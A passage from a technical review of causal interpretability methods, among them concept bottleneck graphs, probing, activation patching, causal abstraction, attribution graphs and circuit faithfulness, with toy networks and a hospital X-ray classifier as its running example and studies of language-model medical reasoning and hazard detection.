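Blocking a concept's path through the graph does not show that a model's decision ignores that concept. De Felice and colleagues tested C2BM with an invented, biased hiring rule for CelebA, in which "attractive" makes a person "qualified", and "qualified" people with a pointy nose should get the job. Holding "qualified" fixed reduced the effect of the "attractive" node on hiring to 0.0 in C2BM. In the stochastic concept bottleneck model, which allows concepts to be correlated, the effect fell only from 30.9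 to 14.8 per cent, and in a bottleneck model with a linear decoder it rose from 12.3 to 21.9 per cent. But C2BM computes the latent vector for "should be hired" from the same photograph, which still shows how attractive the applicant is, so the test does not show whether a rejected applicant with a different face would have got the job.

A patient's self-reported race may be impossible to hide from a medical model, since networks can recognise it from most parts of an X-ray. The guarantee would be much stronger for an attribute the encoder could not detect.

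An inspector could close the gap by using an image generator, as in the framework of Bjøru and colleagues, to change the image as well as the node. Any effect that remained after concepts in a Causal CGM were blocked would have bypassed those concepts, though this test would be less certain than a proof from the graph.

Alternatively, a developer could remove the latent vectors and pass only yes-or-no concepts along the arrows. The graph would then constrain everything the model computes after the concepts, but the results for the reduced Asia data suggest how much accuracy the model can lose when concepts are missing. The encoder could also still recognise a concept by a shortcut, as it did with the coloured digits.

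Neither paper directly answers the bypass objection. Dominici and colleagues justify the vectors by saying that single numbers can seriously reduce accuracy in realistic settings. They also acknowledge that missing or noisy labels can lead to poor graphs and that loops between concepts need special treatment. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on good background knowledge, suitable language models and carefully written prompts, and that discovery algorithms struggle with large graphs. They leave counterfactual questions and hidden common causes to future work. Their last limitation comes closest to the objection. On data unlike the training data, where a hospital would most want the graph's protection, they say the latent vectors may become unreliable, and so may the causal model built on them.

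### Other graph-based designs

Later designs differ mainly in where the graph comes from and how they handle the extra information. The model of Kalampalikis and colleagues takes its graph from an expert and also represents concepts as vectors. The researchers found that the components of one concept's vector were highly correlated with one another but only weakly with those of other concepts. This is the right kind of evidence for a verifier, because it tests whether information about one concept has entered the representation of another. But it cannot rule out that the vectors contain information about something nobody has named, such as the scanner mark.

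*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) proposes CCW-Net, which needs neither a hand-specified causal model nor pairs of images that differ in a single concept. Its training terms come from interventional mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing a total effect into the parts that pass through different intermediate variables. This version of the method does not require knowing which intermediate variables cause which. A developer could measure how much of an effect passes through "spurs" and how much through "narrowing" without first deciding which one causes the other.

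## Tracing causes inside trained networks by intervention

A hospital that has already bought a network may not want to replace it with a concept model. Its engineers can instead look for the network's causal structure by experiment. To answer a question about the type of scanner, they must first find activations that represent the scanner type and that later layers use.

### Probes show presence, not use

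A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from another network's activations. To test whether a layer contains information about the type of scanner, an engineer records the layer's activations for several thousand X-rays from known scanners and trains a probe to predict the scanner from those activations. If the probe succeeds on new images, the layer contains that information. De Jong and colleagues found this kind of evidence when they predicted the medical centre from the features of pathology models.

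The network may still ignore that information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* demonstrates this with a network that adds three whole numbers, x, y and z. It has three hidden units,

- u₁ = x + y
- u₂ = x + y + z
- u₃ = z

and its output is u₂. A probe can recover x + y from u₁ without error. But for the input (1, 2, 3), an engineer can change u₁ from 3 to any other number and the output will still be 6, because u₁ has no effect on it.

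The same study found a similar gap in BERT, a language model that the researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One step is to work out how the objects of the two sentences are related, for example that every odd idea is an idea. Probes detected this relation at nearly every location the researchers checked, but interventions showed that only a few of those locations used it to produce the answer.

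### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether an activation is used by copying it from one run of the network into another:

1. Run the network on a base input b and record the output, y(b).
2. Run it on a source input s and store the activation of interest, h(s).
3. Run it on b again, but overwrite h with the stored value and let the later layers recompute.
4. Compare the new output with the original one.

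The effect of the patch is

effect = y(b; h ← h(s)) − y(b).

Suppose the engineer suspects the scanner mark. She takes a healthy patient's X-ray as the base and creates the source by adding only the mark with an image editor. In this invented example, the disease score is h₁ + 4h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two hidden units. The activations are (0.2, 0.1) for the base and (0.4, 0.9) for the source, so the mark raises the score from 0.6 to 4.0.

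| Activation copied into the base run | Score | Effect | Share of the total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6% |
| h₂ | 3.8 | 3.2 | 94% |

The edited image alone would have shown her that the mark changes the score, but patching also shows that most of the effect passes through h₂. She can then look for other images that activate h₂ strongly, which may reveal a shortcut she had not suspected. If a feature is hard to edit by hand, a generator could produce the pair of images. *RoentMod*, for instance, adds signs of a disease to a real X-ray, so an engineer could add oedema and trace which activations carry its effect to the pneumonia score.

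The shares in the table add up to 100 per cent because the score is a weighted sum, but shares may not do so in a network whose parts interact.

The direction of the copy can also matter. In the earlier classifier with two redundant detectors, copying one detector's inactive state into a sick patient's run changes nothing, but copying its active state into a healthy patient's run makes the classifier report pneumonia. An engineer needs both experiments to learn that the detector is sufficient for the diagnosis but not necessary.

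### Causal abstraction and the swap test

A large patching effect shows that an activation matters, but not what it represents. To find out, a researcher can propose a simple causal model of what the network might be doing and check whether the network responds to interventions as that model predicts. If it always does, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network.

In the adding example, a reasonable hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z. If so, when the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), replacing S with its value from the source should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. To test this, the researcher chooses the part of the network that she thinks represents S, copies its activation from the source run into the base run, and checks whether the output is 12. Researchers call a patch used this way an interchange intervention.

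Two networks both add x, y and z correctly. The two-step network has one hidden unit for x + y and another for z, and adds them. The one-step network is the earlier example, whose output depends only on u₂. The last column of the table covers a million swaps, one for every pair of inputs made from the digits 0 to 9.

| Activation swapped | Output (the hypothesis predicts 12) | Swaps that match the hypothesis |
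|---|---|---|
| Two-step network, unit for x + y | 12 | 100% |
| One-step network, u₁ = x + y | 6 | 6.7% |
| One-step network, u₂ = x + y + z | 15 | 10% |

Both networks are always right, so no test of ordinary inputs and outputs could distinguish them, but the swaps easily do. The swaps also show that unit u₁ is idle, although a probe would have identified it as the location of S.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the general condition. Let L be the network, H the simple model, and τ a translation from the network's values to those of the model. H is an abstraction of L if, for every input x and every intervention i on the matching parts,

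τ(Lᵢ(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x)).

Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and intervening on the simple model.

Networks that solve realistic tasks rarely satisfy this exactly, so researchers report the proportion of swaps that match, called interchange intervention accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for all variables means every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and in the simple model. Lower scores need to be compared with a baseline, such as the score of an irrelevant unit. In the table, the idle unit scores 6.7 per cent because x + y is sometimes the same for both inputs. If the output were only yes or no, an irrelevant unit could match about half the time.

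In the BERT study, the researchers therefore required at least some swaps that should have changed the answer. They took 1,000 examples, each a pair of sentences that BERT had judged correctly, tried swaps between all million ordered combinations of them, and looked for the largest group within which every swap matched. For almost every intermediate step of the logical procedure they tested, they found a location in BERT that matched on a substantial group of examples. An older type of network, which was right 46 per cent of the time compared with BERT's 88, had much smaller groups. This is good evidence that BERT had learned part of the procedure. But a verifier has to worry about the examples outside the group, and the hypothesis does not explain how BERT handles them.

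### Searching for the right direction

The swap tests above assume that a variable has its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues give a two-neuron network for which this assumption leads to the wrong conclusion. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it answers "true" only when both are 1:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying h₁ raises it from −0.34 to 0.60, but the sum is only 1.54 and the answer stays "false". Under the obvious hypothesis, that the network represents each input separately and then combines them, swapping the first variable should have changed the answer to "true".

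The hypothesis is right, but the choice of neurons is wrong because the network's weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, which mixes both inputs into each neuron. If the researcher rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly x₁ and the second is x₂. She can then swap the first coordinate, rotate the activations forward and run the rest of the network. The sum is now 1.88 and the answer is "true", as predicted.

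In a large network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search finds it by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step error reduction that trains a network:

1. The researcher writes the simple causal model and uses it to calculate the correct answer for many swaps.
2. The program starts with some rotation R and turns a layer's activations h into z = Rh.
3. It replaces the coordinates assigned to one variable with their values from the source, and rotates back.
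4. It compares the network's output with the correct answer and adjusts R to reduce the error. The network's own weights never change.

Part of z usually belongs to no variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this remainder as a subspace for activity that does not affect the network's behaviour. The researcher must also decide how many coordinates each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, replaces this manual choice with a mask learned along with the rotation.

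Geiger and colleagues tested the search on a network that looks at two pairs of objects and answers "true" if the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both. The network always answered correctly. The table gives the best proportion of matching swaps in the network's first hidden layer. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| Hypothesis | Learned directions | Whole neurons |
|---|---|---|
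| It computes whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| It computes whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| It stores the identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 |

A researcher who looked only at whole neurons would have rejected the first hypothesis. But the table shows the best of three searches, scored on the same swaps the program used to find the rotation. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses scores on new swaps, which are a fairer test.

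A flexible search may also find a match that training did not create. To check, Geiger and colleagues ran the search on networks with random weights, which could not do the task. It failed on small networks, but scores rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. They took the result as evidence that the search cannot create new behaviour from random structure. The result also suggests that anyone who reports a high score for a very wide layer should report the score for a random network of the same width.

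Even a perfect score can leave doubt about what a direction represents. In another experiment, a BERT model judged pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The search found a subspace that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" on every swap. A further search split this subspace into two parts, one for each word. At that point in the network, the model had stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them. The subspace for matching pairs in the earlier network did not split this way, so that network seems to have represented the relation itself.

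An engineer could use the same method to test whether the type of scanner affects the diagnosis, provided she has images from known scanners and a definite hypothesis about how it does so. Superposition would make it difficult to change the scanner feature without changing others. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, a lesion alone gives the activations (1, 0), and the portable scanner has the direction (−1/2, −√3/2). If she replaces the component along that direction with its value from an image that shows only the portable scanner, the activations become (0.25, −1.30). The scanner total is then 1, as intended, but the lesion total has fallen from 1 to 0.25. If the diagnosis changes, she cannot tell which of the two changes caused it. No rotation solves this, because two neurons have only two perpendicular directions for the three features.

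### Causal maps of whole layers

Alignment search needs a hypothesis to test, but another approach is to disturb the network and map it from what changes. *Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024) introduces one such method, TRACER. It replaces some input features with a baseline value, records how the activations in every layer respond, and measures how similar the layers are. It then merges neighbouring layers that are nearly the same into a single "causal node". In a network that reads handwritten digits, it grouped the eight recorded layers into a chain of four nodes.

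The method identifies redundancy well. Diallo and colleagues used its results to compress the digit network from 11.7 million parameters to 0.06 million, and accuracy fell only from 99.64 to 99.48 per cent. But the map's nodes are groups of layers, not meaningful variables. The map shows that one group feeds the next, which was already fairly clear from the architecture, and a radiologist could not use it to find out whether the network relies on the lesion or the scanner. TRACER also scores input features and generates altered inputs that change the verdict, so it has the same uses and weaknesses as the post-hoc explanations that do this. The experiments covered digits, everyday photographs and network traffic, but no medical data.

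An earlier proposal measures the strength of causal influence between layers without asking what the influence is about. Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, force the units of one layer into random states and calculate how much information about those states reaches the next layer:

EI = I(L₁; L₂) under do(L₁ = random).

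The result is one bit if a unit copies one on-off input and zero if it ignores the input. Because the researcher sets the states at random, any information that arrives must have been caused by the intervention. Mattsson and colleagues found that this quantity changed most when a network's error was falling fastest. Their networks were tiny and used images of digits reduced to 25 pixels, because the calculation takes a lot of computing power.

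### Sparse features and circuits

A map of what a network is doing needs units smaller than a layer and easier to interpret than a neuron. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms, call these units features. A circuit is a group of features and the connections between them that together carry out a particular behaviour.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extract features from language models with a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to imitate the parts of the model that process information at each word position. For activations x in one layer, it computes a long list of feature activations,

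a = JumpReLU(W_enc x),

where JumpReLU keeps a value above a threshold and sets any other value to zero. It then predicts the outputs of that layer and all later ones as weighted sums of the features. Training reduces two quantities together: the error in these predictions and a penalty for having many features active at once. The penalty is meant to counteract superposition. In the example with two neurons, a successful transcoder would have separate features for the lesion, the pacemaker and the portable scanner. Nobody names the features beforehand. Researchers label each one afterwards by reading examples of text that activate it.

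Ameisen and colleagues then build a replacement model, in which features replace the original neurons. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original in 50 per cent of test cases. They had excluded the easiest cases, in which the original was more than 80 per cent confident, so the two may agree more often in general. The agreement is still too low to treat the replacement as the model itself.

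To study one prompt, researchers therefore add a correction term wherever the two models differ. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly for that prompt, but it may still reach the output in a different way. Some of the output may also depend on the correction terms, which nobody can interpret.

The result is an attribution graph for the prompt. Each node is an active feature, an input word, a correction term or a possible output. The strength of the arrow from a source feature s to a target feature t is

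A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the weight of the connection. Suppose one feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6, and another has an activation of 1.5 and a weight of −0.4. They contribute 1.2 and −0.6, so the target receives 0.6 and becomes active if its threshold is lower than that. Every feature's activity is the sum of its incoming arrows in this way, which makes the graph easy to check by arithmetic.

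The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. A pruning program typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the amount of behaviour the graph explains by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so researchers group related features by hand to get a diagram that fits on a page.

The graph also doesn't explain attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a language model draws information from. The method takes the attention pattern as given, so the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why. If a model ignored a patient's blood pressure because its attention was on other words, the graph might not reveal the reason.

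### Checking a graph by intervention

The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues use it to form hypotheses about the original model, which they test by changing features in the original. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024.

In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles the swap test in the adding example, except that the researchers found the intermediate variable in the graph instead of proposing it beforehand.

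In a second test, the model was completing the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. One active feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9.

The interventions have limits as evidence. To suppress a group of features in the Dallas test, the researchers set them to a negative multiple of their original value, which goes further than switching them off. In a study of how the model decides whether it knows an answer, they needed very strong interventions to produce interesting effects, and activating the features for "unknown name" did not make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of that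 mechanism. The procedure also fixes some activations in the earlier layers, so the experiment partly agrees with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues rightly put most weight on changes in the model's output, which the procedure does not fix in advance.

### The preeclampsia example

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how a model answered a medical question. They described to it a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They then asked it which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that involves high blood pressure.

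The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but the model activated features that respond to the word and to discussions of the condition. In the graph, features for the patient's pregnancy and symptoms fed into these preeclampsia features. The preeclampsia features then fed into features for further signs of the disease, which fed into the answer. Pregnancy had the strongest influence, followed by blood pressure. A separate group of features represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can also cause pain in that area.

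To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for other signs of preeclampsia became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder disorders.

The intervention shows that the model's internal representation of preeclampsia affected its choice of answer. The model also wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, but that sentence could not establish this, because the model could have produced it after choosing its answer for some other reason. In terms of Dominici and colleagues' test for causal opacity, the experiment answers an interventional question about a meaningful internal variable in a network that nobody had designed to have one.

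The case was easy, however, with textbook symptoms and one obvious diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues gave three further examples, and these were less tidy:

- **Sudden severe headache.** The model suggested asking about neck stiffness. Features for bleeding around the brain contributed to the answer, which is medically sensible, but features for meningitis were also active although that diagnosis was not particularly likely.
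- **Fever, confusion and a stiff neck.** The model suggested asking about a rash. Features for neck stiffness activated those for meningitis, which favoured the answer.
- **Tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles.** The model suggested asking about chest pain. The symptoms fed clearly into features for heart failure, but only weakly into features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

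They report that the model seems to use many rules of thumb at once, some more clinically sound than others. The third example shows why this should matter to a doctor. Asking about chest pain is reasonable, so it would pass a test that checks only the model's answer, whether or not the model had a good reason for asking.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal estimate, and they do not claim it would hold for medical prompts. They selected their published examples from the successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. An experienced researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. A hospital could therefore study a sample of cases this way, but a doctor could not use the method for each patient. Lindsey and colleagues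 also warn that a search for dangerous reasoning could easily miss it, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Sparse weights, verbal descriptions and common standards

Weight-sparse training, which leaves most of a network's weights at zero, can make circuits easier to trace. Suppose each unit receives input from 1,000 units in the layer below. An output then depends on a billion paths through three layers (1,000³). If training leaves each unit with five incoming connections, there are at most 125 paths (5³), and a person could examine all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, classes weight-sparse training among the methods that build interpretability into a network.

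Unlike a concept bottleneck, a sparse network doesn't need a list of concepts in advance, so its units may still have no obvious meaning, and an engineer would have to work out by experiment what they represent. The method also produces a new network, so a readable circuit in a sparse X-ray classifier would not show that a hospital's existing dense classifier works the same way, even if the two were equally accurate.

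Other researchers try to describe activations in ordinary language. Barez and colleagues survey methods including Patchscopes, which uses a language model to explain its own intermediate representations, and LatentQA, which fine-tunes a model to put activations into words. A doctor could read such a description without learning to use an attribution graph. But like a probe, a description such as "portable scanner" doesn't show that the activation affects the diagnosis. To test that, someone has to change the activation and observe whether the diagnosis changes. The survey also discusses how to validate what models report about themselves.

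Researchers need to know which of these methods find the right structure. They can test the methods on artificial networks, where the person who sets the weights knows the answer. In the one-step adding network, a method that names u₁ as the source of the output is wrong, and any method that considers only whole neurons fails on the two-neuron network. For trained networks the right answer is not known in advance, so researchers have to compare methods by indirect measures such as the proportion of matching swaps. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework with five dimensions for judging claims about mechanisms, but still count evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

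## Whether a recovered causal account is unique, faithful and useful

An engineer who traces a circuit through the hospital's classifier has one account of how the network reaches a diagnosis. She can use it to verify the network only if no other account fits the evidence equally well and it still describes the network on inputs she has not tried. The account must also help someone catch errors or rule them out.

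### Many explanations of one small network

An account is identifiable if the evidence singles it out from its rivals. Méloux and colleagues' *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines whether the usual criteria achieve this in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes "exclusive or", which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

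One strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. The researchers tried every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each unit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or". On average, about 536 readings fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543. The other strategy is to propose a procedure first and use swap tests to look for it in the network. The researchers tried only two procedures. Both passed every swap test, and together they had 159 perfect mappings onto the network's activations.

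An even smaller network, invented here, shows how the same activations can support two readings:

- h₁ = x₁ + x₂
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
- output = 3h₁ − 4h₂

| Inputs equal to 1 | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If an analyst counts h₁ as true when it is at least 1 and h₂ as true only when it is 1.5, then h₁ is "or", h₂ is "and", and the output is "h₁ but not h₂". If she instead counts h₁ as true only when it is 2 and h₂ as true when it is at least 0.5, then h₁ is "and", h₂ is "or", and the output is "h₂ but not h₁". Both readings are correct for all four inputs.

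A swap can distinguish the two readings. If she runs the network on (0, 0) but copies h₁ from a run on (0, 1), h₁ rises to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 3. The first reading predicts a change because "or" has become true, while the second predicts none because "and" is still false. Swap tests are therefore stricter than matching activations, but the 159 mappings show that many accounts can still pass them.

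Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the other. Fewer than 2 per cent of networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding operations beyond four did not clearly reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These counts somewhat exaggerate the variety, because circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately.

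Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. The reply is reasonable if the rival accounts agree about every intervention the verifier cares about, but they may not. Suppose two circuits in a pneumonia classifier are each sufficient for its verdict, and only one of them uses the scanner mark. An engineer who finds only the other one will report that the diagnosis depends on the lesion. Choosing the simplest circuit would not reliably help her, and in the experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. A better safeguard, which the researchers also discuss, is to require a causal justification for every part that an account leaves out.

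### Matching any network to any algorithm

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a causal account and a network under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition requires each variable to have a separate block of the network's activations. But researchers usually transform the activations before dividing them into blocks, so the result depends on which transformations they allow.

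Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, which are linear. The definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible map, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
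- Every layer retains enough information to identify the input.
- For every possible output, some setting of each layer's activations produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because activations that identify the input also determine the value of every variable in the algorithm, so a flexible enough map can read off those values. After a swap, the reverse map can produce activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm gives, which means that the map, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm. If the scanner mark accompanied the lesion in every image, such a map could match the mark model to the procedure "find the lesion, then diagnose", provided the model's layers retained enough of the image.

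Sutter and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises in practice by training flexible maps on the experiment by Geiger and colleagues with two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the proportion of matching swaps fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its intermediate results. With a flexible map, nearly all swaps matched in every layer. The most flexible map matched more than 80 per cent of swaps in a network with random weights.

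They then tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a sentence-completion task. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm first checks the order in which the names appear. A flexible map matched this algorithm perfectly in models of every size before any training. The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the match was close to perfect throughout training.

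One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model, the linear match improved roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers have found one in small recurrent networks. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network, so even a linear map may supply part of the answer. A stricter rule would require each variable to have its own neurons, but *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that researchers typically consider this too strong an assumption for deep networks.

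Another reply is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. The flexible map passed tests on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the researchers tested it on names not used in training, so an ordinary held-out sample is not enough. This requirement seems better for a verifier because it does not depend on a theory of how networks store information. A hospital could fit a map on images from some scanners and test it on images from others.

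### How circuits vary with the analyst's choices

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the network's behaviour on its own. To measure this, a researcher keeps the circuit intact and replaces every activation outside it. A common score is

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty),

where "full" is the intact network's score on the task, "circuit" is the score with only the circuit intact, and "empty" is the score with everything replaced. A result of 1 means that the circuit accounts for the whole difference.

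Whether a circuit appears faithful depends on what value the researcher substitutes for the parts outside it. Suppose a classifier labels an image diseased when a + b exceeds 3.5, where a is 1 if the image shows a lesion and 0 otherwise, and b is always 3. If the researcher replaces b with zero, a circuit containing only a never labels an image diseased. If she replaces b with its average, the same circuit matches the classifier on every image. Both replacements are common, and neither is obviously wrong.

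*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined how circuits in a language model with 156 components change with choices such as the replacement activation, the altered inputs, the measure of success and the sample of prompts. At a fixed circuit size, instability was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so the circuits contained some information. But agreement in what the circuits did was barely above chance, at 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

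The choice of examples alone can change which circuit a method recovers. Researchers often measure the similarity of two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), two samples of examples gave circuits with an overlap of 0.58 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 0.77 on another benchmark. For circuits of equal size, 0.58 means that they share about 73 per cent of their connections. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that a standard method can return substantially different circuits from run to run, even with the same dataset.

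When the researchers used these circuits to steer the model, the effect on its behaviour was almost the same with either sample. The steering method averages over many features, so it is insensitive to which connections the circuit contains. This is convenient for anyone who only wants to change the behaviour, but it makes successful steering weak evidence that the circuit is right in detail.

A low faithfulness score for one case need not mean that the circuit is wrong, because some of the variation comes from the score rather than the circuit. The score divides a circuit's shortfall by the difference between the full and empty scores, so a shortfall of 0.3 lowers faithfulness by 3 percentage points when that difference is 10, but by 300 points when it is 0.1. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), resampling the test examples typically moved the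 estimate by 5.6 points, but by about 122 in one task where the full and empty scores were almost equal. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which the error was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections and about 80 for a larger one, although adding connections should have reduced it. The paper attributes poor scores mainly to the way the measure interacts with the connections' scores, rather than to missing important connections.

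### Circuits on new inputs

Even a perfectly faithful circuit may fail under distribution shift, because some parts of a network have no effect on the inputs used to find it. Suppose a classifier's disease score is

L + max(0, M + P − 1),

where L, M and P are each 1 if the image shows a lesion, has the scanner mark or came from a portable scanner, and otherwise 0. If the first hospital has no portable scanners, P is always 0 and so is the second term. A circuit containing only L reproduces every score there and passes every swap between the hospital's own images. At a second hospital, a healthy patient whose portable scan carries the mark gets a score of 1, the same as a patient with a lesion.

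The engineer could find the second term by setting P to 1 inside the network, but she would first have to suspect that it mattered. Her evidence therefore has the same weakness as a test on held-out patients. She can at least test the circuit on data from elsewhere. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* provides a fair test, which compares the old circuit with one found on the new data and allows for the variation that resampling alone produces. A shortfall of 3 points could be noise, but one of 30 would usually suggest that the network works differently on the new images.

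### Detecting a hazard without correcting the answer

Barez and colleagues organise their survey around the question of whether understanding how models work makes them safer. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested one version of this question, whether researchers who can detect a medical hazard from a language model's internals can also make the model report it.

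The study used 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 144 cases contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. The models had to classify each case by whether it needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 of the hazards (45 per cent). Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck language model with 33,732 medical concepts, detected 51 (35 per cent).

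A probe trained on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, while Qwen's answers had a detection rate of 45.1 per cent. Konrad and colleagues cite the 53-point difference as a gap between internal representations and output behaviour. However, an AUC and a detection rate measure different things. The probe's accuracy was 96 per cent and that of Qwen's answers was 70 per cent, a gap of 26 points. The program that classified Qwen's answers by keywords had also missed some valid warnings. With an improved version, the measured detection rate rose to 72.9 per cent and the original 53-point gap fell to 25.

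The probe may also have used authorship as a shortcut. The physician-written half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, so a probe that only separated cases by author type would have an AUC of about 0.83. The probe's AUC was already 0.964 at the earliest layer, where it could have relied on individual words or style. Qwen probably missed hazards that its activations contained information about, but the size of the gap is uncertain. A probe's success also does not show that the model used the information.

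Basu and colleagues tried four ways of correcting the models. The table shows the effects on hazards the models had originally missed or detected. The Steerling figures cover only the physician-written cases.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress concepts linked to hazards | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
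| Qwen: set 20 sparse features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: patch layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steer layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the relevant concepts in Steerling worked no better than changing random ones. Almost all its concept activations were near zero, and the researchers suspect that most information bypassed the concepts, as it can in the causal graph models.

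Setting the sparse features had no effect, though 3,695 of them were associated with hazards. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But setting random features also had no effect, so the intervention may have been too weak.

The last two methods are nearly the same. Each takes the average difference between Qwen's activations for hazards it detected and for hazards it missed, and adds that difference to the model's activations. At strength 1, both lost as many detections as they gained. At higher strengths, both achieved a net gain, although the paper's conclusion credits only the last method with one. The researchers calculated the difference from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, which favours the method, yet three-quarters of the missed hazards were still missed. The table does not show whether stronger steering also caused false alarms.

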